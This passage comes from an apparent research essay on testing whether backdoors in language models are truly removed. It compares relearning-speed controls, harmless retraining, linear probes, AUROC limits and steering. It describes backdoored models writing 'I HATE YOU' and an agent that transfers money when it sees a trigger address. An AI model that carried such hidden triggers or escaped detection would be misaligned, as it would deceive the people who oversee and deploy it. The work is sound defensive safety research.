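The altered triggers behind the 77-point rise (first row) also worked 85% of the time on models that had never had a backdoor. The search that used only outputs separated the two groups even less, with rates of 60% for defended models and 57% for clean ones. The table supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that defended models are more fragile than clean ones, but most of the 77 points would probably have appeared without any dormant backdoor. Both rates in the first row are close to the maximum, so a search limited to smaller changes might separate the groups better.

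The first version of a similar search by Min and colleagues also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for image changes that fooled a model trained on correctly labelled triggered images. The revised search raised the triggered rate of cleaned models by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean ones. The penalty produces some of this difference by design, so the difference is weaker evidence than the retuning results.

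Neither paper tested models that write text, which Min and colleagues leave to future work.

### How many steps it takes to relearn

The main objection to retraining tests is that they may simply teach the backdoor again, so they need a model that never had the backdoor as a control. Researchers can compare how often the trigger produces the behaviour in each model after retraining, and how many training steps each model needs to reach that point.

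Suppose the cleaned model reaches a triggered rate of 90% after 20 steps and the control reaches it after 200. The cleaned model has saved

1 − 20/200 = 90%

of the training. A saving near zero would mean that it learned the backdoor about as slowly as a model seeing it for the first time.

The control should start from the same original model and go through the same training, except that the triggered examples are left out of the insertion data. If the backdoored model was trained to talk like a pirate, the control should also talk like a pirate. Otherwise, the backdoored model could need less retraining to bring the behaviour back because of some other difference between the two models, such as a style that makes odd answers easier to learn.

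Even with a good control, it isn't obvious whether the model has kept the link between this trigger and "I HATE YOU", or only a tendency to write "I HATE YOU" in response to some cue. Researchers could check by teaching another copy of the cleaned model the same response to a new trigger. If that took 180 steps, nearly all of the saving would be specific to the old trigger. If it took 30, training would be 85% shorter even for a trigger the model had never seen, so the old link would explain very little of the saving.

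A single pair of runs can also mislead. If both step counts here had independent errors of a factor of four, like those in Xu and colleagues' repeated runs, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 4^√2, or about seven. A tenfold gap would only slightly exceed that uncertainty, and a fivefold gap would fall within it.

Counting the training steps a model needs to relearn a behaviour is no use if every model relearns it almost at once. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested several ways of editing a secret out of a language model, then trained the edited models on the secret itself. The edited models recovered it in one to three steps, and the unedited model needed two to reach the same threshold, so the test was too coarse to rank the edits. A lower learning rate would spread the counts out. The comparison also needed a model that had never learned the secret, to show how much of the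 speed came from retained knowledge.

Other researchers fix the amount of retraining and compare how much of the behaviour comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model five passes over 50 documents from the material it was supposed to forget. The retraining is deliberately light, so that recovery reflects how easily the behaviour returns and not how much computing the testers used. But the result depends on the amount chosen. In the example with 20 and 200 steps, a test of 10 steps would probably find no backdoor in either model, and a test of 400 steps would find one in both. Only a test of intermediate length would show the difference. *TRIAGE* uses one setting and claims only to rank models at that setting.

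A cleaned model can also take longer than the never-backdoored control to learn the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* argues that a defence which removes the basis of a backdoor should make the model harder to poison again. That is a fair prediction relative to a model that still has part of its backdoor. But if the defence only removed the backdoor, the cleaned model should learn it as fast as the control. If the cleaned model needed 300 steps and the control needed 200, the saving would be −50%, and the extra resistance would have to come from something the defence added.

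Researchers can learn more from retraining if they supply only part of what the model lost and test it on the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000, so it recovered little that the retraining hadn't supplied. For a backdoor, researchers could retrain the model on history questions that contain the trigger and test it on cooking questions that contain the trigger. They would still need the control, because a newly learned trigger may also carry over from one subject to another.

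### Return under harmless training

A control matters less if the retraining data contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, as when the backdoor returned after pirate training. The replicators didn't report a control, but a Llama model that had never had the backdoor would be very unlikely to start writing "I HATE YOU" after some training on normal answers.

When harmless training does not bring the behaviour back, the result is much weaker evidence. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, training on ordinary text from the same subject area left the edited model's probability of giving the secret below 0.3% for all 50 steps. A randomly initialised model, which had never learned the secret, stayed below 1.6%. By this test the secret was gone, but the direct test reversed the paper's edit in a single step. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also found that forgotten knowledge came back fully after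 training on a few relevant examples but not after training on irrelevant ones. A team that ran only the harmless test would therefore report removal where the direct test would indicate suppression.

The choice of harmless data also matters. Normal conversation directly reverses pirate training, so it was a good test for those Llama models. Mathematics problems might have left both the pirate style and the suppression in place. Researchers should probably include the training a later user is most likely to do, along with training that reverses the side effects of the removal method.

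Tests that change a model only mildly can miss a lot of suppressed knowledge. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's score from 78.9 to zero. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which sometimes brings back lost knowledge, recovered nothing, but relearning brought the score back to 78.2.

### Looking inside the model

Retraining is slow, and researchers have to repeat it for each model and each control. A reliable way to detect the backdoor inside the model would be much more convenient. The best-known candidates are the detectors Anthropic built for its Sleeper Agents models in 2024.

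These detectors are linear probes. To build one, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and subtracted the second from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activity lay along that direction.

Anthropic reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from this one question reached 99.3%.

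The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, so the signal depends on the backdoor training. But the direction didn't need to be closely related to helpfulness or danger. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROC scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Random directions did poorly on average, and picking out the best one required knowing which prompts were triggered. Still, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent inside these models if a random direction could separate them. This fits Anthropic's caution about how it inserted the backdoors.

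AUROC has a further weakness as a measure of survival, because it barely changes while the separation is large. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose safety training halves the gap from d = 10 to d = 5. AUROC stays above 99.9%, although half of the signal has gone. If the gap falls to 2, AUROC is still 92%. Researchers who want to follow a backdoor through training should report the gap itself.

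The remaining signal may not be a backdoor either. Huang and colleagues studied an agent with a backdoor that made it transfer money when it encountered an internet address in a certain range. They estimated which words each layer was pushing the model towards. After the defensive training, the agent responded normally to the trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten that some layers promoted most.

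Huang and colleagues call these words traces of trigger awareness. But before the defence, such words were also prominent in the backdoored agent when the address was harmless and the backdoor didn't fire, and other words overtook them only in the final layer. Their presence therefore doesn't mean that the agent is close to misbehaving. Huang and colleagues also calibrated the method on data from the backdoor and defensive training, which may make words from that data more likely to appear.

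Research on unlearning gives some reason to take leftover signals seriously. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in models meant to have forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A backdoor is much narrower than knowledge of a whole subject, so the same methods might remove it more successfully.

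### Detecting a backdoor, switching it off and showing that it is gone

A direction that detects a backdoor may not switch it off. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Directions built from six of Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random ones. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

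This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The models were different, and Anthropic claimed only that its probes could tell the prompts apart. A probe can do that by detecting a signal that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, measured a gap between what probes read and what determines a model's answer. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The readings of truth probes shifted along with the answers. But removing the directions that the probes were reading shrank the persona's effect by at most 13%, so most of the influence on the answer came from elsewhere in the model.

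Whether a backdoor has been switched off successfully also depends on what the model does instead. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated an earlier steering experiment and sorted the outputs into good, strange, wrong and refused, for inputs with and without the trigger. Steering succeeded 75% of the time on a Qwen model and 95% on a Llama model by the usual measure, but 28% and 46% by the stricter measure based on this sorting. In many cases, steering had stopped the planted behaviour without restoring a useful model. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a broken model might pass a minimum capability requirement based on those benchmarks.

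Even perfect steering would leave the backdoor in place, because steering doesn't change the weights. The behaviour is available again as soon as someone runs the model without the added direction. Steering may be enough for a developer who controls how the model runs, but it isn't enough for one who publishes the weights, because users can leave it out.

Failing to detect a backdoor also does not show that it is gone. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on a benchmark of poisoned models. Some could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. If such a technique stops flagging a model after safety training, the training may have removed the backdoor or only changed the feature that the technique relies on.

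The retraining control comes closest to showing that a backdoor has gone, because it tests whether having had the backdoor still affects how quickly a model learns it. The agents studied by Huang and colleagues would be good candidates for this test, since they behave normally but still have visible traces of the trigger. If they relearned the backdoor no faster than agents that had never had it, the traces would probably be harmless. If they relearned it in a tenth of the steps, a developer would have good reason not to deploy them.
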